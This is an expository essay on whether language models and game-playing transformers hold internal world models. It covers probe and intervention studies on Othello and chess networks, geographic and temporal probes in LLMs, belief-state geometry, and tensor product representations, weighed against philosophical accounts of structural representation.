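Suppose that one direction in the activations records whose disc is on d4 and another records whose turn it is. The disc is black if it is "mine" and Black is to move, or if it is "yours" and White is to move. As in the earlier example, where a disc was black when two numbers differed, no weighted sum can compute this, which is why the black/white probes failed. A linear probe can still find the empty squares. About 47% of squares are empty in an average position, so a probe that found all of them and picked disc colours at random would score about 73%, close to what the black/white probes achieved.

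Other researchers have repeated the result. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports accuracies that rise from 90.8% to 99.5% over the eight layers, and a linear probe also succeeded on a single-layer network. *From States to Dynamics* (2026) reports accuracies between 99.4% and 99.5% in each upper layer, measured on 1,000 new games.

Linear probes also make interventions simpler. Nanda and colleagues just took the probe's direction p for the desired answer and added a multiple of it at every layer:

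x′ = x + αp.

To turn a "yours" disc into a "mine" disc, they added the "mine" direction for that square. This left 0.10 errors on average, compared with 2.72 without an intervention and 0.12 with the older method. They also removed discs, which Li and colleagues had not tried, by adding the "empty" direction. This worked even better, leaving 0.02 errors instead of 2.73.

The interventions support the view that "mine" and "yours" are the network's own categories, which an easy readout alone would not show. Some of the attention heads, the parallel units that make up the attention mechanism in each layer, provide further support. Some attend only to the moves of the player whose turn it is and others only to the opponent's, so each head switches between odd and even moves as the turn changes. The categories also suit the task, because the rule for legal moves is the same for both players when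 it is stated in terms of "my" discs and "your" discs. The network therefore needs one rule instead of the two it would need for black and white.

We should therefore be careful about which content we ascribe to the network. "It represents d4 as the opponent's" fits the evidence better than "it represents d4 as black", though the latter is a natural description for someone looking at a board. Nanda and colleagues warn against "projecting our preconceptions" onto a network. They imagine a physics model with a neuron that tracks the square of the distance between two objects. We could call this a nonlinear representation of distance, but because gravity depends on the squared distance, we could equally call it a linear representation of the quantity the model needs.

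### How the network arrives at the board

After finding that the model represents the board linearly, Nanda and colleagues could trace parts of how it computes the board state. A square is empty if it was empty at the start and nobody has played there, and attention in the first layer passes on information about which squares have been played. A probe could tell empty squares from occupied ones with 76.8% accuracy before this step and 98.9% after it. The direction for "empty" points almost opposite to the signal that the square has been played, with a cosine similarity of −0.86 (−1 would mean exactly opposite).

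The network also represents which discs the latest move has captured. When Nanda and colleagues subtracted the "flipped" direction for a captured disc from the network's activations, its predictions shifted towards the moves that would be legal if that disc had not flipped. The average number of errors fell from 1.69 to 0.49, a clear effect but weaker than that of changing the square directly.

Nanda and colleagues compared the earliest layer in which all 64 squares were right with the earliest layer in which the predicted moves were right. From about the thirtieth move onwards, the moves were sometimes right in an earlier layer than the board, and this became more common towards the end of the game. It also happened when they checked only the squares needed to make the moves legal. This doesn't fit a simple account in which the network works out the board and then finds the legal moves.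 Late in the game, most of the few empty squares are legal moves, so the network may have a shortcut. It does not rely on the shortcut alone, however, since interventions on its representation of the board after move 30 still reduced the errors from 1.99 to 0.11.

### Chess and the skill of the players

Nanda and colleagues' method succeeded only on the network trained on random games and worked poorly on the one trained on human games. This raised the possibility that networks represent a board only when they have millions of artificial games to learn from. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, suspected that there had been too few human games. Chess is much more popular than Othello, so Karvonen could download 16 million games from Lichess, about 120 times as many as in the human Othello data.

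The input was a standard written record such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", with each character as a separate token, so the networks had to learn even that "N", "f" and "3" together describe a move. Karvonen trained an 8-layer network, which produced legal moves 99.6% of the time, and a 16-layer network, which did so 99.8% of the time. In a sample of 100 games, each one differed from every game in the training data by the tenth turn.

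A chess square can be blank or hold one of six kinds of piece in either colour, which makes 13 possible states. Karvonen used the turn-relative labels and trained separate linear probes for White's moves and Black's moves. The probes correctly identified the state of 99.6% of squares in the larger network and 99.1% in the smaller one, compared with about 75% in networks with random weights. Blank squares are common in chess and could inflate these figures, but the probes also scored above 0.97 out of 1 for each kind of piece, compared with 0.47 to 0.69 in the networks with random weights.

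To test whether the chess networks used their representations of the board, Karvonen erased a piece that a network was about to move from its activations, leaving the written record of the game unchanged. Without this intervention, the networks often tried to move the missing piece, and only about 41% of their moves were legal on the altered board. With it, 92% of the larger network's moves and 90.4% of the smaller one's were legal. The intervention was less precise than in Othello, because erasing one pawn also made the represented positions of other pawns less distinct.

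In human games, unlike random ones, strong and weak players choose different moves, so knowing how good the players are helps predict the next move. Karvonen trained a probe to distinguish players rated below 1550 on the Elo scale, a standard measure of chess strength, from those rated above 2050. The probe was right 90.5% of the time for the larger network and 69.3% of the time when that network had random weights.

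Karvonen then computed a "skill" direction by subtracting the network's average activations in weak players' games from those in strong players' games. Adding this direction to the larger network's activations raised its score only slightly in ordinary games against the chess program Stockfish, from 69.6% to 72.3%. But in games that started with 20 random moves, the score rose from 16.7% to 43.2%. Karvonen suggests that random moves resemble those of weak players, so the network predicts more weak moves. The skill probe did classify 99.4% of these games as low-skill.

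The chess networks represent a player's skill, which has no location on the board. If putting a marker on a map always means "X is here", as Camp argues, then the networks must represent at least this information in some other way. Their representation of the board could still be map-like, with other information stored alongside it.

### Other architectures and other rules

The early Othello results came from one kind of transformer. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven models: GPT-2, T5, Bart, Flan-T5, Mistral, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. After training on the full set of synthetic games, each model's top prediction was an illegal move less than 0.1% of the time, whether or not the model had been pretrained on ordinary text. When the models had to produce two moves in a row, the error rates rose to between 2.8% and 6.2%.

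Yuan and Søgaard also wanted evidence that did not depend on probes. A probe can pick up accidental correlations, and probes for single squares reveal little about how the information is arranged as a whole. They gave two models the same games and looked for a linear transformation from one model's activations to the other's. After alignment, the average similarity was between 69% and 97%, depending on the models, the data and the method. They regard this as stronger evidence for a world model than the earlier probe results.

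That seems too generous, because the test compares the models with each other and not with the board, and two models that receive the same moves could resemble each other for many reasons. The models compared had also learned from only 20,000 games, and when those games were synthetic, their top predictions were still illegal about a quarter to a third of the time. In some example positions, the square whose vector was closest to that of the preferred move was also next to it on the board. This is more direct evidence about whether the models represent space, but a few examples cannot establish a pattern.

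In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) changed the rules of Othello. In one of their variants, only the two outermost discs of a captured row turn over. In another, captured discs disappear from the board, and players may move to any square next to one of their own discs. Linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" worked on networks trained on each variant, so these turn-relative labels are not specific to the ordinary rules.

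Researchers also trained networks on a mixture of ordinary Othello and one variant. They could change a network's representation of the board in one game using directions from a probe for the other game, and this worked almost as well as using the probe for the same game, so the network's representations of the two games' boards were related.

In a further test, the second game was ordinary Othello with the tokens scrambled, so that the token for one square stood for another. The probe directions for the two games at first seemed unrelated, with a cosine similarity of 0.03, but Chawla and colleagues found a rotation that raised the similarity to 0.98. A rotation turns all the vectors together and keeps the distances and angles among them, so the two boards shared the pattern of relations among their directions.

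For comparison, shuffled directions reached a similarity of 0.68 after the best rotation, which is why such similarities need a baseline. This number does not carry over to Yuan and Søgaard's results because their set-up was different.

### How much one can predict without computing flips

Probe accuracies also need a baseline, and untrained networks have not provided a stable one. Linear probes on untrained networks were right about 73% of the time for Li and colleagues but only about 35% for Nanda and colleagues, which is worse than always answering "empty". A baseline from an untrained network also doesn't measure how much of the board one could guess from simple facts about the moves.

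Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, measures this directly. The "floor" is the accuracy that a predictor can reach from a limited description of the input, without access to the network. The "ceiling" is the accuracy that the full input allows. Garg calls the gap between them the headroom, and asks how much of it a probe recovers:

U = (accuracy − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

In Othello the ceiling is 1, because the moves determine the board. The floor depends on what the limited description includes. A predictor given only the number of moves so far and the position of the square was right 62% of the time. Adding some information about the last four moves raised this to 66%. The fullest description also included whether anyone had played on the square, which player it was and how long ago, but it left out flips, so it described the board as if discs never turned over.

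A board that records each new disc but never flips any is wrong about only one square after Black opens with c4. It still shows d4 as white, although the move turned that disc black. The board becomes less accurate as more discs are flipped. Over whole games, a predictor that tracked the board this way was right about 80% of all squares, but only about 64% of occupied ones.

Garg trained new probes on the network of Li and colleagues, with these results:

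| | Black, white or empty | Mine, yours or empty |
|---|---|---|
| Always the most common answer | 46% | 46% |
| Floor without flips | 80% | 81% |
| Linear probe | 74% | 99% |
| Nonlinear probe | 89% | 98% |
| Headroom recovered by the linear probe | none (below the floor) | 92% |
| Headroom recovered by the nonlinear probe | 45% | 92% |

The linear black/white probe does worse than a predictor that ignores flips, so its 74% accuracy is no evidence that the network has computed any captures. With turn-relative (mine/yours) labels, a linear probe recovers nearly all the information that flips add. In another test, Garg gave linear predictors the flip-free description and then added the network's activations. This improved the mine/yours predictions by 18 percentage points but did not improve the black/white predictions.

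So the activations contain the effects of the flips, but a linear probe for black and white cannot recover them. The 45% for the nonlinear probe is probably also too low, because Garg trained it on only about 4,700 positions per square, fewer than Li and colleagues used. Putting their accuracy of 98.3% into the formula with the same floor gives a share of over 90%, although their test positions were different.

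Garg points out that the floor could also be higher, because a predictor with rough rules for guessing flips would beat one that ignores them. A higher floor would reduce the share that the probes recover. The chess results still lack a comparable floor. The written record usually gives the piece and the square it moves to, so noting the last piece to land on each square would probably get much of the board right.

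High scores also do not show how the network works out which discs to flip. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes the network as updating the board and then using it to predict legal moves, but looks for simple rules in single neurons.

### Square by square

Chawla and colleagues use "world model" for any internal representation from which one can reconstruct the current state of whatever produced the data. The Othello network has a world model in this sense, because one can read the state of each square from its activations far more accurately than the flip-free baseline, and changing the state encoded there changes the predicted moves as the rules require.

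All of this evidence concerns individual squares, with the probes giving a separate answer for each of the 64. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) notes that such a collection of answers ignores the fact that squares and colours are distinct concepts. The same answers could come from a list of 64 independent entries or from a representation with the layout of a board.

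A few hints suggest that the networks represent the board's layout. Li and colleagues plotted their probe vectors in three dimensions and drew lines between those for neighbouring squares. For the trained networks, the result looked somewhat like the board's grid. But the untrained network gave a jumbled version of the same grid, so part of the pattern does not come from learning the game. The plot also cannot show whether later layers use the arrangement.

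In Karvonen's interventions, subtracting the direction for a piece was enough to remove it, without adding the direction for a blank square. The networks then sometimes moved another piece onto the square, as if it were empty. Similarly, erasing a marker from a map usually leaves a place that counts as empty. However, the probe learned its directions by contrasting the 13 possible answers, so subtracting "my pawn" may also push the activations towards "blank". A list of sentences would also behave this way if it came with the rule that every square it doesn't mention is empty.

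## Places, dates and probabilities as positions in activation space

Latitude, longitude and time are continuous, unlike the squares of an Othello board, so a network that represents them needs a way to encode "slightly further north" or "a few years later". In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) looked for such quantities in language models trained on ordinary text and tried to extract a literal map of the world.

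### Coordinates from the names of places

Gurnee and Tegmark compiled six lists of names. Three contain places with their latitudes and longitudes. The other three contain historical figures with their years of death; songs, films and books with their release dates; and *New York Times* headlines with their publication dates. They ran each name separately through Llama-2 and Pythia models and stored the activations for its last token at every layer.

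Their probes were linear regressions, which output numbers instead of choosing among answers. If A is a table with one activation vector per row and Y is a table of the true coordinates, the regression finds the weights W that minimize

‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖².

The first term is the squared error of the predictions. The second penalizes large weights, which makes it harder for the probe to memorize individual places. Multiplying a new place's activation vector by W gives its predicted location.

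The table gives results for the largest model, Llama-2 with 70 billion weights. R² measures the fit on names outside the probe's training data, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. The proximity error is the share of names whose predicted locations are closer to a place's true location than the place's own predicted location is, so random guessing would give 0.5. For the last column, the researchers withheld a whole country, state, borough, century, decade or year from the probe's training data and tested the probe on it.

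| List | Names | R² | Proximity error | Proximity error, block withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World | 39,585 | 0.911 | 0.071 | 0.164 |
| United States | 29,997 | 0.864 | 0.121 | 0.188 |
| New York City | 19,838 | 0.359 | 0.262 | 0.433 |
| Historical figures | 37,539 | 0.835 | 0.115 | 0.119 |
| Songs, films and books | 31,321 | 0.885 | 0.105 | 0.122 |
| Headlines | 28,389 | 0.746 | 0.182 | 0.200 |

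Nonlinear probes did hardly any better than linear ones, and larger models did better than smaller ones. Even with an R² of 0.911, the typical error is about 30% of the coordinates' standard deviation, since √(1 − 0.911) ≈ 0.3.

A probe's good fit does not show that the network represents coordinates. Gurnee and Tegmark imagine a network that represents only which country a place is in, with a separate direction for each country. The probe could learn the latitudes itself, giving "in France" a weight of 46 and "in Italy" a weight of 43, roughly the latitudes of their centres. It would then predict that every place is in the middle of its country.

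Withholding a country from the probe's training data tests this, because the probe can't learn a weight for that country. The error on the world list more than doubled but stayed well below chance. The probe usually put the withheld country in the right direction relative to the others, but at the wrong coordinates. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the network has spatial features of its own, which the probe converts into latitude and longitude. They concede that a hierarchy of regions that cross national borders could produce the same result. The evidence for dates is more convincing, since withholding a century hardly affected the error for historical figures.

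They also found single neurons whose activation follows location or date, and intervened on a few of them in the smallest Llama-2 model. One neuron has a correlation of 0.77 with release dates. The researchers gave the model the title and creator of a song, a film or a book, followed by "was written in 19", and fixed this neuron at different values. In all three cases, this could change the decade that the model predicted. They only set the location neurons to zero, which made the model worse at predicting words such as "Europe" and the codes for tropical climates. These neurons matter for text about geography, but none of the interventions changed the location that the model represents for a place. A test comparable to the Othello interventions would shift the vector for a city to another location and check whether the model's answers about its neighbours and distances changed to match.

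### Geography from word counts

Gary Marcus, who wrote the 2019 book *Rebooting AI* with Ernest Davis, largely accepted these results but denied that they revealed a map. Sentences about Texas often mention both Dallas and Austin, and sentences about the Great Lakes often mention both Chicago and Milwaukee. Anything that tracks which words occur together will therefore correlate with geography.

As Gurnee and Tegmark acknowledge, earlier work had found spatial information in text. Max Louwerse and Rolf Zwaan recovered the approximate relative positions of cities in 2009, and Louwerse and Nick Benesh reported in 2012 that *The Lord of the Rings* encodes the layout of Middle-earth. One way to recover such a layout is to count how often each pair of place names occurs in the same stretch of text and treat frequent pairs as close together. Multidimensional scaling then places the names on a plane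 so that the distances between them match the distances estimated from the counts as closely as possible. The resulting layout may be rotated or mirrored, because the counts don't determine compass directions.

Gurnee and Tegmark reply that the earlier studies covered only a few hundred well-known cities and found fairly weak correlations. But a closer fit does not answer Marcus if word statistics still explain it. Williams (2025) describes the general problem in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* Activations may match the world only because they match something else that matches the world, and their match with that other thing may explain the system's behaviour. Here, the other thing would be the pattern of words in the training text.

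Still, a layout's origin does not determine whether it is a map. Someone could draw a rough map of Texas from word counts and use it to navigate. The stronger part of the objection is about whether the model uses the layout as a map. Davis, whom Marcus quotes, noted that the extracted world map puts a fair number of North American cities in the Atlantic. He bet that if we asked the model how far one of these cities is from a correctly placed one, its answer would not match the distance on this map. Gurnee and Tegmark's experiments do not show whether he was right.

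Some of the map's errors may come from the probe. A regression with an imperfect fit pulls its predictions towards the average. If the average longitude on the list were 0°, an R² of 0.91 would on average move cities at 75° west, such as Philadelphia, to about 68° west, in the ocean. But this could not explain cities placed thousands of miles from the coast.

Davis also objected that the model represents longitude as a line from −180 to 180, without connecting the two ends. But the researchers chose those numbers as the probe's target. On that scale, Fiji, at about 178° east, and Samoa, at about 172° west, differ by 350, though they are only 10 degrees of longitude apart. A probe for positions on a three-dimensional globe could test whether the network's own layout connects the two ends.

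### Stored places and a changing board

The Othello network has to work out a new board in every game, but the location of Paris stays the same. A language model can therefore store that location in its weights, like the stored attitudes that Chalmers describes, and retrieve it when the name appears.

In the Othello network, a single vector encodes all 64 squares, whereas in Gurnee and Tegmark's experiment each vector encodes one place, and the researchers assembled the printed world map from 39,585 separate runs. The model may therefore have something more like a gazetteer, the index of an atlas that gives coordinates for each name. Like Pratt's list of coordinates, this could already be partly a map. Later layers would have to compare the coordinates of different places for the network to use it as one.

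### Layouts learned from a prompt

Park, Lee and colleagues (2025, *ICLR*) arranged 16 unrelated words, such as "apple" and "sand", as places on a four-by-four grid. They generated a list of words by moving repeatedly from one word to a random neighbour, and gave Llama-3.1-8B only this list as a prompt. When the list was long enough, the average activations for the words formed a grid if plotted along the two directions in which they varied most.

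Park and colleagues measured this with the quantity

E = Σ ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖²,

where hᵢ is the average activation vector for word i and the sum covers all pairs of neighbours on the grid. E is small when neighbouring words have similar activations. It reached its minimum shortly before the model's predictions of the next word improved rapidly.

In another test, the words were the days of the week, arranged on a ring in scrambled order. The ordinary weekly ring, learned in training, remained in the two strongest directions of the activations, and the new ring, learned from the prompt, appeared in the next two.

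The worry about word statistics is especially strong here, because a random walk only records which words occur next to each other. A model could do well by copying a word that had previously appeared next to the current one. Park and colleagues calculated how accurate copying would be and found that it could not explain how the model's accuracy rose. Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026), in *Belief or Circuitry?*, mixed walks on two different graphs and found both layouts in the activations at once, in separate sets of directions. When they transplanted late-layer activations from one prompt into another, the model's preference for one graph transferred almost completely. They conclude that the model infers the structure and copies recent transitions in parallel.

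Davis's question about use applies to these layouts too. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) found the same kind of layouts in the Gemma 3 and OLMo 2 models. After the walk, they gave the models examples of a rule, such as pairing each word with the word two cells below it, and asked them to apply it to another word. Accuracy was only about 40% on the four-by-four grid. When the prompt listed each word's coordinates, some models exceeded 75%, so the rule was not too hard for them.

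Lepori and colleagues call a representation "inert" for a task if one can decode it but it plays no causal part in the response. By this standard, the layouts were largely inert for the new task. The models could rarely use them for anything except continuing the walk, so the layouts lacked a printed map's usefulness for journeys its maker never planned.

### Probabilities as points in a triangle

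A position in activation space can also represent how likely different possibilities are. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on sequences from hidden Markov models. At each step, a hidden Markov model emits a token and moves to one of several hidden states, with fixed probabilities that depend on its current state. An observer sees only the tokens, so even an ideal observer can only assign a probability to each state.

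Shai and colleagues call this set of probabilities a "belief state". In this literature, "belief" means a probability distribution over states, not a propositional attitude.

Each new token changes the distribution by Bayes' rule. If η is a row of probabilities, one for each state, and the observer receives token x, the new row is

η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**),

where T⁽ˣ⁾ is a table of the probabilities of emitting x and moving from one state to another, and **1** is a column of ones, so the denominator just adds up the numbers in ηT⁽ˣ⁾. One process in the experiments, called Mess3, has three states and three tokens, A, B and C. This is its table for A:

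```
          to 1       to 2       to 3
from 1    0.765      0.00375    0.00375
from 2    0.0425     0.0675     0.00375
from 3    0.0425     0.00375    0.0675
```

Suppose the observer starts with a probability of 1/3 for each state and then receives A. Multiplying each row of the table for A by 1/3 and adding up the columns gives 0.283, 0.025 and 0.025. Their sum, 0.333, is the probability of receiving A. Dividing by it gives the new probabilities, (0.85, 0.075, 0.075). If the next token is B, the same calculation with the table for B gives about (0.36, 0.59, 0.05).

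Three probabilities that add up to one correspond to a point in a triangle. Each corner stands for certainty about one state, and the centre stands for equal probabilities. In the example, the point moves from the centre towards the first corner, then towards the edge between the first two. For Mess3, the points that an observer can reach form a fractal.

The transformer received only tokens, not the hidden states or their probabilities. Yet with linear regression, Shai and colleagues found a plane in its 64-dimensional activations on which the points formed almost the same fractal. When they shuffled the pairing of inputs and belief states, all the points collapsed to the centre, so the regression had not simply forced the activations into that shape.

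In Mess3, the belief state is closely tied to the probabilities for the next token, which the network has to compute anyway. Another process emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the first two differ. Many of its 36 belief states give the same prediction for the next token but different predictions for later ones. Distances between the network's representations, read from all layers together, matched distances between belief states (R² = 0.95) much better than distances between next-token predictions (R² = 0.31). The network therefore retained information that was useful only for predicting later tokens. The experiments decoded belief states from the network's representations but did not intervene on them, and did not test whether the network computed belief states by a Bayesian calculation.

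### Several parts at once

An ideal observer who sees the moves of an Othello game always knows the position. Shai and colleagues suggest that this is why networks trained on games represent board states. But a space with a corner for each possible position would need far more dimensions than any network has.

In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer on a single stream of tokens that combined five hidden processes, each with a three-dimensional state. Nothing in the tokens indicated that there were five processes. A joint representation of all combinations would need 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, while a separate distribution for each process would need only 5 × 2 = 10. After training, 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in the activations, and the directions for different processes were nearly perpendicular.

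Separate distributions lose any correlation between the parts. Suppose two coins always land the same way up. A joint distribution gives heads-heads and tails-tails a probability of 1/2 each. Separate distributions give each coin even odds, which makes all four combinations seem equally likely. To test networks on correlated parts, the researchers randomly replaced some tokens, so that an ideal observer's probabilities for the five processes became correlated. The networks still settled into about ten dimensions early in training, and added more later if there was a lot of noise. *Transformers learn factored representations* interprets this as a built-in bias towards representing the parts separately.

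The same arithmetic suggests why a probe for each square might work so well in Othello. Sixty-four separate distributions over "mine", "yours" and "empty" need 64 × 2 = 128 dimensions, which fit easily into the network's 512. When the position is certain, separate distributions also lose no information, because there are no correlations between squares. This is only an analogy, since the experiments did not include board games. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) extends the approach to two agents that respond to each other, and reports separate linear representations of each agent's belief state.

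### Curved paths between hypotheses

In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) studied uncertainty in the pretrained language model Llama-3.2-1B. They prompted it with lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution, for example with a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of 100. After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next number closely resembled the true distribution. As the researchers varied the mean from 300 to 700, the activations moved along a smooth curve.

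They then tried to shift the model's predictions from a mean of 300 to a mean of 500. The usual method, moving halfway along the straight line between the average activations for 300 and 700, produced the right mean but far too wide a spread. Moving along the curve instead kept the spread close to 100. Similarly, a straight line between two cities on a globe runs underground, so a route through real places has to follow the surface.

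This experiment intervenes on a continuous position, which the geographical experiments do not. It also shows that a linear probe can read a quantity accurately even when shifting activations along the probe's direction is a poor way to change that quantity. However, the position that changed represented a hypothesis about where the numbers came from, not a place.

### A map of the world or of possibilities

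The triangle for Mess3 maps the observer's possible states of information, not the three hidden states themselves. Its corners are all the same distance apart, and they would be for any three possibilities, however those were related. This fits well with the view of propositions as sets of possible situations. After tokens A and B, the proposition that the process is not in state 3 has a probability of 0.36 + 0.59 = 0.95, the sum of the probabilities of states 1 and 2. Moving the point towards one corner also lowers the probability of at least one other state. This resembles the automatic updating of a map, but it happens with any set of probabilities that must add up to one, however a network stores them.

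Sarfati and colleagues' curve is more like a map, because nearby points represent similar hypotheses and the points are in the same order as the means. It is still a map of possibilities, and the current activation marks the hypothesis that best fits the numbers so far.

It matters which kind of space a network has because a midpoint means something different in each. A point halfway between two corners of the triangle means that two states are equally likely, while a point halfway between two cities on a world map is a third place. Suppose a language model receives the name "Boston" and its activations are an even mixture of those for the cities in Massachusetts and Lincolnshire. A linear probe for coordinates would put Boston in the middle of the Atlantic. Some of the misplaced cities that Davis noticed might be cases of this kind, in which the model's activations mix two possible locations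 on land and the probe outputs a point in the sea between them.

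## Whether a decoded board state is a list, a map or a set of bound symbols

A linear probe for the Othello board has a separate direction for every pairing of one of the 64 squares with one of the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty". It will therefore find 192 directions whether the network stores the board as a list, a map or a set of bound symbols. In a list, each fact, such as "d4 is yours" or "e4 is mine", has its own vehicle, unrelated to the rest. In a map, the vehicles for neighbouring squares resemble each other, so that together they match the layout of the board. This resemblance does not change the number of directions, because the probe learns to classify squares and not to compare them. With bound symbols, the network has one reusable vehicle for each square and one for each label, and it combines them as a sentence combines words.

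Evidence about the format has to come from relations among the directions, and from whether the network uses those relations. Even a perfectly accurate probe doesn't show whether the vehicle for "d4 is yours" has parts, or how it is related to the vehicle for "e4 is yours", and neither do interventions on single squares.

### Correspondences that a system uses

In a structural correspondence, each item in one set has a partner in another set, and the relations among the items match the relations among their partners. The matching relations can differ in kind. Nearness on a board, for example, could correspond to similarity between vectors. Artiga (2026) describes structuralism as the view that mechanisms which use such correspondences are paradigm cases of representation and differ from mere detectors. Its defenders include Gerard O'Brien and Jon Opie, William Ramsey, and Nicholas Shea.

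Correspondences are too common for one alone to count as representation. Williams notes that distances among activity patterns in a frog's brain might by chance match distances among asteroids in a distant galaxy, which would explain nothing about the frog. Structuralists therefore also require that the system use the correspondence in a way that explains its success at some task. O'Brien and Opie speak of interpreting the correspondence, and Shea speaks of exploiting it.

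In a structural representation, a relation among vehicles itself represents a relation among the things they stand for. Shea, in *Organized Representations Forming a Computationally Useful Processing Structure*, uses honeybees to illustrate a relation among vehicles that goes unused. A bee that has found nectar performs a dance in which more waggles mean a greater distance. Similar dances therefore mean similar distances, but the other bees respond to each dance separately and never compare two of them. Shea calls this "mere organization" because the relation between the dances has no content of its own.

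Place cells are a plausible example. These neurons in the hippocampus are each active when the animal is in a particular place. When one cell activates another, it represents that the two places are near each other. When an animal plans a route, place cells activate one another in chains, and picking the shortest chain is a way of picking the shortest route.

In the Othello network, the vectors for the adjacent squares d4 and e4 might be more similar than those for d4 and h8. This could be mere organization, and the board would be a structural representation in Shea's sense only if later layers used that similarity, for instance to work out which squares lie in a line.

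### What the structure is about

Williams asks whether the system's processing responds to the internal relation at all, and whether the system's success depends on how well that relation matches something outside it. Neurons may differ slightly in hue, for instance, and their hues might happen to match something in the environment, but no process in the brain responds to hue.

Williams discusses a study of language models by Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick. When a model answered "Warsaw" to a question about the capital of Poland, certain layers added a particular vector to its activations. Adding the same vector while the model processed a prompt about China led to "Beijing". The effect was unreliable, and the intervention did nothing in 37% of cases. Williams speculates that a model might compute the offset from "France" to "Paris" and apply it to "Poland", in which case the relation between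 two vectors would affect the output. The counterpart in Othello would be an offset for "one square down and to the right" that worked from any square.

What counts as success is less clear for a model that only receives and produces text. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagine an octopus that taps an undersea telegraph cable and learns which signals follow which. They argue that however well it imitates the messages, it cannot connect the signal "coconut" with coconuts. Williams replies that a system's tasks depend on what its training reinforced. Suppose Poland moved its capital to Kraków and hardly anyone noticed. A model that still answered "Warsaw" would be wrong about Poland but would correctly predict what people write. Training on next-word prediction rewards only matching what people write, but later training on human ratings can also penalize an answer for being false.

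Even a purely predictive model might track real geography as a step towards predicting text. To test this, Williams proposes adjusting the activations' geometry to fit either the real relations or the word statistics more closely, and checking which change helps the model more. The real relations and the word statistics differ for pairs such as Nigeria and Lagos, which often appear together although Lagos is not the capital.

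In a related experiment in 2023, Chen and colleagues used a probe for coordinates to push a model's activations for a city away from the city's true location, and the model became worse at naming the country. This comes closer to showing that a model uses the geography it encodes than Gurnee and Tegmark's neuron interventions did. Williams has reservations because the researchers scored the answers against the facts, although the models had only learned to predict text, and because they did not compare the effect with that of any rival structure.

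The Othello case is simpler. In random games, the possible next moves depend only on the position, so a network can predict them by tracking the position. A program generated the games, and the moves and rules fully determine the position, so there is no physical board that the network lacks access to. But its success could depend only on getting each square right, and not on how the vectors for the squares are arranged. Even if neighbouring squares have similar vectors, that could be because those squares tend to fill up and change colour together, rather than because the network represents them as neighbours.

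### Binding a label to a square

In 1990, Paul Smolensky proposed a way for neural networks to represent symbolic structures, called a tensor product representation. It has a vector for each role and a vector for each filler. In Othello, the squares are the roles and the labels are the fillers. To bind a label to a square, one multiplies every number in the square's vector by every number in the label's vector, which gives a small table. The whole board is the sum of these tables:

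B = Σₛ rₛ f_y(s)ᵀ,

where rₛ is the vector for square s and f_y(s) is the vector for the label on that square.

Take a board with only two squares and these vectors:

```
r(d4) = (0.6,  0.8)       f(mine)  = ( 1,  1)
r(e4) = (0.8, -0.6)       f(yours) = ( 1, -1)
                          f(empty) = (-1,  0)
```

If d4 is mine and e4 is yours, the tables are:

```
d4 with mine       e4 with yours      sum B
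 0.6   0.6          0.8  -0.8          1.4  -0.2
 0.8   0.8         -0.6   0.6          0.2   1.4
```

No single number in B belongs to d4 or to e4, but one can recover each square by computing a score for every label:

score(s, c) = rₛᵀ B f_c.

Multiplying B by r(d4) gives (1, 1), which is exactly the vector for "mine". The scores are 2 for "mine", 0 for "yours" and −1 for "empty". For e4, the result is (1, −1), so "yours" gets the highest score.

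Without binding, the network would not represent which label goes with which square. The plain sum r(d4) + f(mine) + r(e4) + f(yours) is the same whether d4 is mine and e4 yours or the other way round. In the tensor product, swapping the labels changes the −0.2 in B to 0.2 and the lower 1.4 to −1.4.

The two square vectors in this example are perpendicular, so the squares don't interfere with each other. If r(d4) were (1, 0) and r(e4) were (0.6, 0.8), reading d4 would also pick up 0.6 of what is on e4. The scores for d4 would then be 2.0 for "mine", 1.2 for "yours" and −1.6 for "empty", so the answer would still be right, but by a smaller margin.

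This scheme is not specific to space. The roles could be the lover and the beloved, and the fillers Bob and Mary. *Predication as Structural Representation; Concepts as Information Compression-Decompression Hubs* reports a related view of Shea's, that the way elements combine in a propositional representation puts few constraints on which relations it can represent. The essay questions whether this prevents propositional representations from being structural. For Othello, bound symbols and maps are compatible. If the vectors for the squares were related to each other as the squares are, and the network used those relations, it would have a map whose markers were reusable symbols, like a board diagram with letters.

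### A probe made of squares and labels

In *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg tested whether the 192 directions have parts of this kind. Their probe learns a vector for each of the 64 squares, a vector for each of the three labels, and a linear map M that turns the network's activation vector x into a table B = M(x). It then scores each label with the formula above.

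With 52 numbers for each square and two for each label, the probe was about 99% accurate, like the linear probes, but needed 56,582 weights instead of their 98,304. The label vectors resembled those in the two-square example. One axis separated empty squares from occupied ones, and the other separated "mine" from "yours".

The number 52 matters because it is less than 64, the number of squares. A probe that represents each square with 64 numbers can reserve one number for each square, so it can reproduce any set of 64 separate classifiers. Two numbers per label are always enough, because softmax depends only on the differences among the three scores. A 64-number probe would therefore succeed even if the labels on different squares had nothing in common. Lee and colleagues confirmed that the directions of a probe this size were almost identical to those of the linear probes. With fewer than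 64 numbers, the square vectors can't all be perpendicular, so the probe has to rely on some redundancy in how the network encodes the board.

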